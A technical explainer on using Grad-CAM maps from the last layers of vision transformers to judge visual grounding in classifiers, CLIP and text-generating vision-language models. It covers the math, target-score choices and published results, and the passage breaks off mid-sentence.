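# Grad-CAM on the Final Layer of a Vision Encoder as a Measure of Visual Grounding

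## What the measure is and the models it is used on

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that raise a neural network's score for a chosen output. For example, if a model captions a photograph "a dog beside a bicycle", a researcher may want to know whether the model used the pixels that show the dog to produce the word "dog". It might instead have used a lead hanging from the handlebars, or learned that captions of parks often mention dogs. To check, the researcher traces the model's score for "dog" back to the end of the vision encoder (the part of the model that turns the image into numerical vectors) and sees whether the resulting map highlights the animal. A separate map for "bicycle" should highlight a different region.

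Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that slides small filters across the picture and so keeps a grid of responses from layer to layer. Models such as CLIP and LLaVA usually encode the image with a transformer, which handles space differently.

### Inside the vision encoder

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, split images into square patches and fed them to a transformer as a sequence, like words in a language model. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest of their models, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the sequence. The patch's vector at each layer of the network is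 called its patch token. The model also places an extra vector, the CLS token (for "class"), at the start of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any location in the image, but its value after the last layer is the only input to the classifier.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each layer every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the token a mixture of the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, one such operation computes

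$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and they can mix information between distant patches as well as neighbouring ones. By the last layer, the token at a patch of grass may hold a good deal of information about the dog. A hot square on a map drawn at that layer therefore marks a token that mattered, but the information in that token may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that deep layers often lose the strictly local structure that convolutional networks keep.

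A logit is the raw score a model gives an output before it converts scores into probabilities. A gradient measures how fast that score would change if one internal value changed slightly and the others at the same layer stayed fixed. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to a grid of internal values and uses it to weight the grid's channels, each of which holds one number per location. It then adds the weighted channels and keeps only the positive results, which form the map. Because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes around the current image, the map may not predict the effect of a much larger change, such as removing the dog altogether.

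Researchers can also plot the attention weights directly, without using a gradient. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026) objects that such plots may reflect how the network routes information between tokens rather than the evidence behind its output. The useful layers and heads also differ from model to model. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) gives much the same reason for adding Grad-CAM to attention maps, and also calls the gradient a causal signal. That seems too strong for a local slope, though the gradient is at least computed from the output being explained.

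### Three kinds of model

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so the target score is the logit of one label. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, Selvaraju and colleagues computed one map for "boxer" and another for "tiger cat", and each map highlighted the matching animal. The computation uses no text, and a concept missing from the list, such as "red car", has no score to trace. If the classifier is a vision transformer that predicts from its CLS token, the patch tokens output by the last layer do not affect the score. The image patches affect it only through the information that the CLS token receives from them inside the network.

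CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a single vector u, another turns a piece of text into a single vector v, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two, meaning how nearly they point in the same direction:

$$S = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports training on 400 million image-text pairs, after which a user can get a target score for any phrase, such as "red car", without training the model further. The score is for the whole phrase. In *SurgXBench*, a comparison of six models on frames from keyhole surgery, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "The grasper is in the image", so the gradient of the score reflects the full sentence as well as the word "grasper". Wall and colleagues point out that a "dog" map made this way therefore differs in meaning from a classifier's,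 because it marks regions that contribute to a match between an image and a text.

In CLIP, the CLS vector is aligned with text but the patch vectors are not, so the simpler method of comparing the word "dog" directly with each patch vector does not work. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports this problem and uses a different encoder, TIPSv2, for its patch-level experiments. Grad-CAM avoids the problem by starting from the similarity score and working back through the CLS vector to the patches.

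LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL generate text. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder followed by a projection layer maps visual features into the vector space of a language model, and another module embeds the prompt. The language model, or decoder, takes both sets of vectors as one sequence and produces a probability for every possible next text token (a word or piece of a word). The target score is the decoder's logit for "dog" at the step where it writes "dog", and the gradient passes back through the decoder and the projection layer to the vision encoder. In LLaVA, the decoder receives the patch tokens themselves, so they have a direct path to the score, which they lack in CLIP.

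Models differ in how much image detail they pass to the language decoder. According to Shukla and Kira, LLaVA-1.5 and similar models pass a dense set of image tokens, typically 256 or 576. InstructBLIP compresses the image into a small fixed number of query tokens, for instance 32, which no longer correspond to locations in the image. Qwen2-VL varies the number of tokens with the image's resolution. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that models often do better on tasks needing fine detail when the connection between encoder and decoder preserves features than when it compresses them. A map taken from the end of the vision encoder keeps its spatial grid in all three models because that layer comes before any such compression, but the map cannot show how much detail reaches the decoder.

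Earlier words in the caption can also affect the map. When the decoder reaches "bicycle", its input includes "a dog beside a" as well as the photograph. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found that the map for "fork" in a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B highlighted regions belonging to "plate", an earlier word in the same caption. Across randomly paired maps, words more closely related in the text had more similar maps. These maps come from the decoder's visual features, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to the vision encoder, but a Grad-CAM map there starts from the same kind of logit.

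The text of the prompt can also contribute to a model's answer. Cheng and colleagues used CLEANN, a causal-analysis tool, to study LLaVA's answers about surgical instruments. Although they used the five attention heads most focused on the image, CLEANN identified many text tokens as direct contributors, and most of the contributing image tokens lay outside the clinically relevant regions. The two examples they show in detail establish that this happens but are too few to estimate how often.

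### Localisation, faithfulness and grounding

Researchers use these heatmaps to assess three different things. Localisation accuracy, which Li and colleagues call plausibility, is how well the map matches a box or outline that a person has drawn around the dog. It can be computed from the map and the drawing without running the model again. Faithfulness is how well the map matches whatever affected the model's output. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it separately from localisation, by covering patches of the image and measuring how much the score changed. Visual grounding is how much the word "dog" depends on the evidence of a dog in the image.

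Grounding is a property of the model, whereas localisation accuracy and faithfulness are properties of the map. If a model writes "dog" because of the lead on the handlebars, a perfectly faithful map can show that the word is not grounded by highlighting the lead. A map can also highlight the dog accurately even though the model wrote "dog" for other reasons.

An experiment in the original *Grad-CAM* paper comes close to this last case. The researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the classifier VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers interpreted this as robustness to adversarial noise. But it also shows that a map can locate an object correctly when the model has all but ruled out its label, so a well-placed map is weak evidence of what the model will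 answer.

In some cases in the surgical comparison, the model's answer was right but the three properties did not coincide. SurgVLP, a CLIP-style model trained on surgical lecture videos, recognised a grasper with a higher score than CLIP or BLIP (another general model), but its map was hot in areas away from the instrument. Cheng and colleagues then blacked out the hottest regions in a set of frames and scored the frames again. The correct description dropped out of SurgVLP's top five in 28.2% of the frames where it had previously been included.

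In one of those frames, the blacked-out area missed the instrument. The map had poor localisation accuracy but some faithfulness, because the hot region did affect the answer, which relied on something other than the instrument. In another frame, the blacked-out area covered the instrument, and the correct description kept its rank. That map was hot in the right place, but the answer did not depend on what was there. Black patches are unusual in surgical images, so some of the lost answers may be due to the patches themselves rather than the missing evidence.

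Faithfulness is harder to test in models that generate text. Li and colleagues do not test it. They argue that a decoder given an altered image writes a different text, so there is no matching word in the same context to compare. Instead, they score agreement with human-drawn masks. The difficulty is real, but their choice leaves faithfulness unmeasured in the family of models where the gradient has the longest path.

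### What researchers use the maps for

Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues examined, 135 used the maps only as illustrations. An illustration can still help researchers find bias in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures used for training, and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. That rise is evidence, independent of the maps, that the classifier had relied on gender. Most illustrations lack such evidence. For models that answer questions about charts, *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) adapts a relative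 of Grad-CAM that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and gives a separate result for each word of the question.

Grad-CAM is also used to compare models. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers visualisations from two classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had labelled correctly. The workers rated the models' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a finer pixel-level one, and by 1.00 with the pixel-level method alone. Li and colleagues go further and infer from a better-looking map that a model's vision is better aligned with its text, which assumes that the maps are equally faithful in every model.

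The surgical results show how much a conclusion can depend on that assumption. PeskaVLP, another surgical model, was the best of the six at recognising hooks, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.741. Yet when it was right, only 6.6% of the hottest area in its maps fell inside the boxes around the hooks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that surgical models may rely on visual shortcuts, because the general models' maps overlapped the instruments more. But they applied ordinary Grad-CAM to the surgical models' convolutional encoders and gradient-weighted attention rollout, which accumulates attention across layers, to CLIP's transformer. Some of the gap in overlap may therefore come from the mapping methods rather than the models.

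A smaller group of researchers builds the map into a working system, for example to propose the outline of an object or to choose which patches to mask. Shukla and Kira use it to steer a caption as the model generates it. They strengthen or loosen the decoder's attention depending on how well that attention overlaps with the Grad-CAM maps of the concepts just named. Wall and colleagues note that in such systems, an ambiguity in how the map was computed affects the model's output as well as the reader's interpretation of a figure.

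## Computing a Grad-CAM map for a named concept

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016 for image classifiers that end in a particular way. In these classifiers the last convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the image. The network averages each channel over all its locations, and one layer of learned weights turns the averages into a logit for every class. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of locations, and $w^c_k$ the learned weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is then

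$$Y^c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The two forms contain the same terms in a different order. In the second, the bracket gives one number per location, and the logit is the average of those numbers. CAM draws these numbers as a heatmap, so each square of its map for "dog" shows exactly how much that location of the layer contributed to the "dog" logit.

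Many networks don't end this way. VGG-16 has several more layers between its last convolutional layer and its class scores, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. To use CAM on it, a researcher has to replace those layers and retrain the network. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two versions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered VGG-16 got the top label wrong for 33.40% of images and the original for 30.38%. The architecture CAM requires may be unusable for captioning and question answering.

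### Gradients in place of learned weights

Grad-CAM keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from gradients. Let $y^c$ be the target score for concept $c$. The weight of channel $k$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the channel's activations, averaged over all locations:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

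$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM and CAM agree on a network built for CAM. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ enters the logit with the coefficient $w^c_k/Z$, so the gradient equals $w^c_k/Z$ at every location, and so does its average. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights multiplied by $1/Z$, a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled for display. Selvaraju and colleagues' results on GoogLeNet, which already has the final layers CAM requires, are consistent with this. Boxes drawn from the CAM and Grad-CAM maps had the same localisation error, 60.09% for the top label and 49.34% for the top five.

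On other networks the gradient varies between locations, and the map no longer divides the score exactly. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation of the layers after $A$, meaning a straight-line approximation of a curved function around the current image. Averaging the gradients adds further error. But the method needs only a differentiable path from the activations to the score, which can be a class logit, a word in a caption or an answer to a question.

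### Why the last convolutional layer, and why the ReLU

Deeper layers of a convolutional network respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers don't preserve where those things are. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore chose the last convolutional layer, the deepest one that still has a grid, expecting it to offer the best balance of meaning and location. Their maps for "tiger cat" in AlexNet and VGG-16 got worse at layers closer to the input, where each unit covers a small area and responds to local texture. In a 200-layer residual network, maps from the last set of layers highlighted the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier sets with a finer grid did not. This evidence comes from visual inspection of maps from convolutional networks. A vision transformer has several tensors that could take the place of $A$, and the same reasoning doesn't determine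 which one to use.

The ReLU limits the map to locations where the weighted sum is positive. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative locations probably belong to other categories in the image. In their ImageNet localisation test, which required both the right label and a box around the object, removing the ReLU raised the top-label error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Letting only positive gradients pass backwards through the network raised the error even more, to 83.95%. Two other changes had little effect. Using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average gave an error of 59.96%. Using the absolute value of the gradients gave 58.19%, slightly better than the standard method. Absolute values erase the difference between a channel that raises the score and one that lowers it, so a variant can produce more accurate boxes while its map carries less information about the model.

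The ReLU also discards locations where the weighted sum is negative, which a researcher may want to see. Negating the gradients before computing the weighted sum makes the ReLU keep those locations instead. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what lies in those regions should make the model more confident in the concept.

### From the raw map to the picture

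The raw map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, which has a 14 × 14 grid in VGG-16. To lay it over the photograph, researchers enlarge it, either by repeating each value (nearest-neighbour interpolation) or by blending neighbouring values smoothly (bilinear interpolation). The smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from this blending. Wall and colleagues give the usual rescaling, min-max normalisation, as

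$$\hat{L}^c = \frac{L^c - \min(L^c)}{\max(L^c) - \min(L^c)}$$

which sets the lowest value in the map to 0 and the highest to 1.

A layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the activations and the gradients of the "dog" score are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.4\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

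The gradients of channel 1 add up to 0.4, and dividing by four locations gives a weight of 0.1. Those of channel 2 add up to 0.8, which gives a weight of 0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

All four values are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The minimum is 0.2 and the maximum 0.6, and the normalised map is

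$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row now looks empty, although both of its squares had positive values before normalisation. Normalisation also removes the map's overall scale, so the result would be identical if every gradient were a thousand times smaller and the image hardly affected the score. A bright red patch therefore shows where the map is highest, but not how strongly the score depends on the image. If the ReLU leaves zeros everywhere, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a special rule.

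Suppose the same image has a second target, "bicycle", whose weights are 0.1 and −0.2. The weighted sum is [0.4, −0.6; −0.2, 0.2]. After the ReLU it is [0.4, 0; 0, 0.2], and the normalised map is [1, 0; 0, 0.5]. Without the ReLU, min-max normalisation would give [1, 0; 0.4, 0.8], and the bottom-left square would look fairly warm despite its negative value.

### What each target score measures

The dog and bicycle maps use the same activations and differ only because their target scores differ, so the choice of score determines which concept a map is for.

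| Model | Target score | Question for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Logit of the label "dog" | Which features raise the score for "dog", however the other labels do? |
| CLIP | Similarity between the image and "a photo of a dog" | Which features bring the image closer to this text? |
| CLIP with competing prompts | Probability of the "dog" prompt after a softmax | Which features favour "dog" over the other prompts? |
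| Matching model, such as BLIP | Logit for "the text matches" | Which features support a match with the whole text? |
| Text-writing model, such as LLaVA | Decoder's logit for "dog" at one step | Which features raise "dog" as the next token, given the text so far? |

**Class logits.** For a classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax (the step that turns logits into probabilities). This lets a researcher compute a map for a label that the model didn't choose. They asked a model that picks from 1,000 possible answers, "What color is the firehydrant?" The map for "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant, the one for "yellow" covered its yellow cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A raw logit isn't normalized against the scores of other classes, which helps to explain how the map for "boxer" could highlight the dog in the doctored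 photograph that VGG-16 labelled an airliner.

**CLIP similarity.** With CLIP, the target is the image's similarity to a text, so the wording of the text affects the map. In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used Grad-CAM maps from CLIP to outline objects, a system they call CLIP-ES. Their maps for "person" tended to cover only the face. They suspected that CLIP treats "person" and "clothes" as separate, and replaced the word with "person with clothes, people, human". The overlap with human-drawn outlines rose from 43.6% to 51.6%. A map that misses the body may therefore accurately show how CLIP matches the word "person", and a user who wants a map of the whole figure needs text that describes it.

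They also compared prompt templates and chose "a clean origami {}.", with the class name in the braces, because it spread the model's probability most evenly over the classes present in an image. A more even spread tended to go with better maps. Since the template wasn't chosen for its meaning, the choice is weak evidence of how CLIP handles that wording in ordinary text.

**Similarity after a softmax.** A raw similarity score has a weakness that CLIP-ES was designed to correct. Boats are usually on water and trains on rails, and captions often mention several things at once, so the map for "boat" may spread over the sea. Lin and colleagues therefore write one prompt per class, compute the logit $Y^c$ for each, and take the gradient of the softmax probability

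$$s^c = \frac{\exp(Y^c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(Y^{c'})}$$

If $\alpha^c_k$ is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight for prompt $c$, their formula for the new weight can be rearranged as

$$\beta^c_k = s^c\sum_{c'\neq c} s^{c'}\left(\alpha^c_k - \alpha^{c'}_k\right)$$

Each competing prompt's weights are subtracted in proportion to its probability, so a channel that helps "boat" and "water" equally cancels out between the two. In the small example, if "dog" and "bicycle" are the only prompts and each has a probability of 0.5, the weights for "dog" change from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0 and 0.1. The normalised map becomes [0, 1; 0.33, 0]. The top-left square, which was 0.4 in both raw maps, is now 0 because it did not help distinguish the two prompts.

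Lin and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They measured IoU, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. Mean IoU rose from 49.4% to 53.3% when the 20 object classes competed in a softmax, and to 58.6% with added prompts for typical backgrounds. Together, the two changes raised IoU from 43.8% to 57.5% for "train" and by 22.8 percentage points for "boat". Most of the average gain depends on a list of backgrounds written by hand for these classes. If the list for "boat" omits water, the method does not subtract water from the map.

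The competition also causes a problem when two named things are both in the picture. If "dog" takes most of the probability, the map for "bicycle" loses every channel that helps "dog" more than "bicycle". Lin and colleagues noticed this in images with several labels, which is why they wanted a template that spread the probability evenly. To check a caption, it would make sense to leave the caption's other concepts out of the competition and keep only false alternatives.

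The scale of the logits also begins to matter. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, which builds on CLIP-ES, defines the logit as the cosine similarity divided by a temperature $\tau$.

In that 2023 paper's formula, the temperature does not change a raw similarity map, because it scales every gradient by the same factor, which normalisation removes. Inside a softmax, the temperature controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring prompts, and therefore which competing prompts affect the map.

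In CLIP-ES, Lin and colleagues also change the model. They compute the image vector from the average of the patch tokens, whereas CLIP takes it from the CLS token. Average IoU was 58.6% with their version and 43.8% with CLIP's own. The better map is therefore computed from a score that CLIP doesn't normally produce, which is fine for outlining objects but makes the map weaker evidence about CLIP.

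**Image-text matching.** In a matching model such as BLIP, the text tokens attend to the image tokens before a classifier decides whether the two match. Wall and colleagues describe how to get a separate map for each word from the attention weights. If $F^h_{ji}$ is the attention that word $j$ pays to patch $i$ in head $h$, $N$ is the number of patches and $y$ is the logit for a match, then

$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial F^h_{ji}},\qquad L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}F^h_{ji}\Big)$$

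The target $y$ is the same for every word, so the map for "dog" marks the patches that "dog" attends to in heads where that attention supports a match with the whole sentence. In some models the classifier reads only a CLS token on the text side, so the gradients for ordinary words may vanish in later layers. A variant for those models takes the head weights from the CLS token instead. All the words then share one set of weights, and their maps differ only in attention. A researcher can also trace the match logit back to the vision encoder, but this gives only one map for the whole sentence because the encoder's activations have no separate row for each word.

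For models that write text, Shukla and Kira use the decoder's logit for the concept's token as the Grad-CAM target. This logit depends on the prompt and the earlier words as well as the image. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) reports that applying Grad-CAM token by token to such models gives noisy and unreliable maps.

If a caption mentions a dog twice, the decoder relies almost entirely on the photograph to produce the first "dog". It can copy the second from the text, so the gradient that reaches the image may be tiny. Normalisation hides this difference by stretching both maps to the same range. Earlier words can also make the map highlight their own objects, as "plate" did in the map for "fork".

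The researcher can choose the text because it is an input. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for individual words by feeding a captioning model a human-written caption, then taking the score of each visual word at its position. This lets a researcher compare "dog" and "cat" at the same point in the same sentence, but the map may be for a word the model would not have written.

Li and colleagues start from a raw map that leaves out most of this context. They multiply the decoder's final vector for each image patch by the output weights for the word, much as CAM does, and keep the positive values. In a decoder where the image comes first and cannot attend to later text, "fork" gets the same raw map wherever it occurs in the caption. The map shows which patches resemble the word, whereas the gradient of a logit measures how the model's score for the word at one step changes with the image features.

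A researcher can also choose between the word's logit and its log-probability. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the word's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all tokens' logits. Like CLIP-ES's softmax, the log-probability compares the word with alternatives, in this case the whole vocabulary. A raw logit can rise without making the word more likely if the logits of all the other tokens rise by the same amount.

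### Words in several pieces, and phrases

Language models often split a word into several tokens, and the image may affect only some of them. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it answered Leonardo da Vinci. They then blurred the picture completely and measured the probability of each token in the same answer. The probabilities of "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" hardly changed. Once the model has written the start of the name, it can complete the rest without using the image. A Grad-CAM map for "inci" would still have a bright peak after normalisation.

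For a single concept, the first piece of the word is therefore the more natural target, though it can be ambiguous when many words begin the same way. Xing and colleagues' measurement offers a way to check. For each token $a_t$ they compute

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde{I}, Q)$$

where $I$ is the image, $\tilde{I}$ the blurred image, $Q$ the question and $a_{<t}$ the earlier part of the answer. They keep the tokens for which this difference exceeds a threshold, and use the sum of their log-probabilities as the target. Scoring the whole answer against the blurred image takes only one extra pass through the model.

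Their rule always drops the first token of the answer, because that token often sets the structure of the sentence. This works for full sentences, but if the model answers only "Dog", the rule drops the concept itself. A user who wants a map for a named concept should therefore apply the test only to the tokens of its name.

When a word is split into pieces, Li and colleagues make a map for each piece and, when scoring, keep the one that best overlaps the human-drawn outline. This gives long words more chances to score well, and the method works only when there is an outline to compare with.

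Shukla and Kira extract phrases such as "red sports car" as well as single nouns and adjectives, but they define the target for a single token, and "red", "sports" and "car" may have quite different maps. One option is to use the log-probability of the whole phrase as the target, which is the sum of the three tokens' log-probabilities. The gradients then add up too, so the token with the largest gradients dominates, and positive evidence for one word can cancel negative evidence for another before the ReLU. Computing a separate map for each token avoids this cancellation and shows whether "red" and "car" fall on the same object.

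CLIP encodes a phrase such as "red car" as a single vector, so its Grad-CAM map can't show how much each word contributed. Computing the map from the softmax probability of "red car" against "blue car" would help, because the parts of the car that support both phrases equally cancel out, and the regions that remain should relate to the colour.

### When the target is too broad

The two concepts in the small example show the effect of a target that includes too much. The weights were 0.1 and 0.2 for "dog", and 0.1 and −0.2 for "bicycle". For the sum of the two scores, the weights are 0.2 and 0, and the map is [0.8, 0; 0, 0.4]. The top-right square, which had the highest value for "dog", is now zero. Unlike the softmax, which kept what distinguished the two concepts, the sum keeps what they have in common.

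The log-probability of a complete caption is a reasonable target when the question is which parts of an image support the caption as a whole. Selvaraju and colleagues used it this way. For one photograph, the map covered the pizza and the man, both named in the caption, and left out a nearby woman whom the caption didn't mention. But a reader can't tell from such a map whether the model's score for the word "man" depends on the man or on the pizza.

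Xing and colleagues compared the whole answer with their selected tokens as targets for a different kind of map, which they find by optimisation. They removed pixels in the order given by the map and measured how fast the model's score fell, where a lower number means a faster fall. Selecting tokens improved the result from 0.403 to 0.366 on the MMVP benchmark, but the whole answer did slightly better on the MMStar benchmark, at 0.286 against 0.292. In the reverse test, which restores pixels to a blurred image and where higher is better, selecting tokens scored 0.953 on MMStar, against 0.906 for the whole answer. The narrower target did better in most of these comparisons, but by a modest amount.

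The problem is more serious in *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which draws conclusions about named objects from the maps. Xu and colleagues argue that some hallucinations begin in the visual features rather than in the language model's priors. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and made a map for each answer with Smooth Grad-CAM, which averages the maps from several copies of the image with added noise. They measured the entropy of 500 maps from hallucinated cases and 500 from correct ones, where higher entropy means a more spread-out map. The hallucinated cases had 5.1% higher entropy when the object was present and 6.2% lower entropy when it was absent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model's attention misses objects that are present and concentrates on irrelevant regions when they are absent.

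Their target score is a sum of output logits:

$$z_{\text{answer}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

They don't define $n$, which can be read in two ways that lead to very different maps. The notation usually means a list of scores with one entry per token in the vocabulary, but the label "answer" suggests one entry per token in the answer.

If the sum runs over the vocabulary, the target has no connection with the dog, because "dog", "Yes", "No" and every other token get the same weight. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit raises the sum without changing any probability. Lowering the "No" logit by 1 and raising the "Yes" logit by 1 could reverse the answer, yet the sum would stay the same. The map would therefore mark regions that raise or lower all the logits together, which has no effect on what the model writes.

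The map makes more sense if the sum runs over the answer's tokens. For the answer "Yes", it would show what raises the logit of "Yes", and the question would specify the dog. But the target then changes with the answer. When a dog is present, the maps are for "Yes" in correct cases and "No" in hallucinated ones, and the reverse is true when no dog is present. Some of the difference in entropy could therefore come from comparing maps for two different words. With a longer answer, such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image", the sum would also include the logits of "there", "is" and "the".

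Xu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on the maps. Adding noise to the images lowered LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, from 0.842 to 0.739. Replacing the vision encoder with a stronger one raised accuracy to 0.864. These results support the claim that visual features matter to hallucination, but they can't show where in the image the model went wrong. A better Grad-CAM target for locating the error would be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", computed for every image whatever the model answered. Anything that raised both logits equally would cancel, and the maps for correct and hallucinated cases would both show which regions favored "Yes" over "No" when the model was asked about the dog.

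## Choosing the layer and tensor in the vision encoder

A vision transformer is a stack of blocks with the same structure. ViT-B/16, the base-size model with 16-pixel patches, has 12 of them. Each block computes several tensors, so "the final layer" could refer to any of those in the last block. Depending on which tensor is used, a map for "dog" can cover the dog, cover the grass around it or be completely blank.

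### Six tensors inside one block

Each block works in two steps. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (MLP) transforms each token separately. Layer normalisation (LN), which rescales the numbers in each token to a standard mean and spread, comes before both steps. The block adds the result of each step to the tokens that went in. If $X$ holds the incoming tokens as rows, the block computes

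$$R = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}_1(X)),\qquad \mathrm{Output} = R + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(R))$$

Wall and colleagues identify six tensors in this sequence that could serve as Grad-CAM's activation tensor.

| Tensor | Shape in ViT-B/16 | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation output | 197 × 768 | Tokens about to enter self-attention |
| Attention matrix | 197 × 197 in each of 12 heads | How much each token draws on every other token |
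| Head output | 197 × 64 in each of 12 heads | The mixture of values that each token receives |
| Second normalisation output | 197 × 768 | Tokens about to enter the feed-forward network |
| Feed-forward output | 197 × 768 | What the feed-forward network adds to each token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | Tokens that go on to the next block |

The 197 rows are the 196 patch tokens and the CLS token. In block 12, the first normalisation output already reflects relationships between patches, because the tokens have been through attention in the eleven earlier blocks. Wall and colleagues argue that the first normalisation output doesn't reflect these relationships because it comes before attention, but it comes before only its own block's attention. The choice of tensor within a late block therefore probably affects locality less than the choice between an early block and a late one.

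The attention matrix has no feature channels, so researchers usually treat the 12 heads as channels and keep only the CLS row, which holds the CLS token's attention to each of the 196 patches. A map made from the head output needs the patch rows. Wall and colleagues suggest taking the CLS row there too, but that row is a single vector of 64 numbers with no entry for each patch.

### From a list of tokens to a grid

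Apart from the attention matrix, these tensors are lists of tokens with no height or width. To get a grid, the software drops the CLS token and arranges the other 196 tokens in 14 rows of 14, in the order in which the model cut up the image. The 768 numbers in each token then act as Grad-CAM's channels. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library, does the same for a larger model and turns 145 tokens into a 12 × 12 grid. Some models have additional tokens without a location, such as DeiT's distillation token, and the software has to drop those too.

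The weights can come from two places. Let $F_{i,k}$ be channel $k$ of token $i$, $N$ the number of patches and $y$ the target score. The weight of a channel is either the average gradient over the patch tokens or the gradient at the CLS token:

$$\alpha_k^{\mathrm{patch}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{i,k}},\qquad \alpha_k^{\mathrm{CLS}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{\mathrm{cls},k}}$$

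The patch average corresponds directly to the original Grad-CAM formula. With either set of weights, the map's value at each patch is the weighted sum of that patch token's channels, passed through the ReLU.

### Why the final output can give a blank map

In a standard classifier, and in CLIP, the score depends on the last block's output only through the CLS token. If $z_{\mathrm{cls}}$ and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the tokens in that output, then $y = f(z_{\mathrm{cls}})$. Changing a patch token at this point has no effect on the score, so

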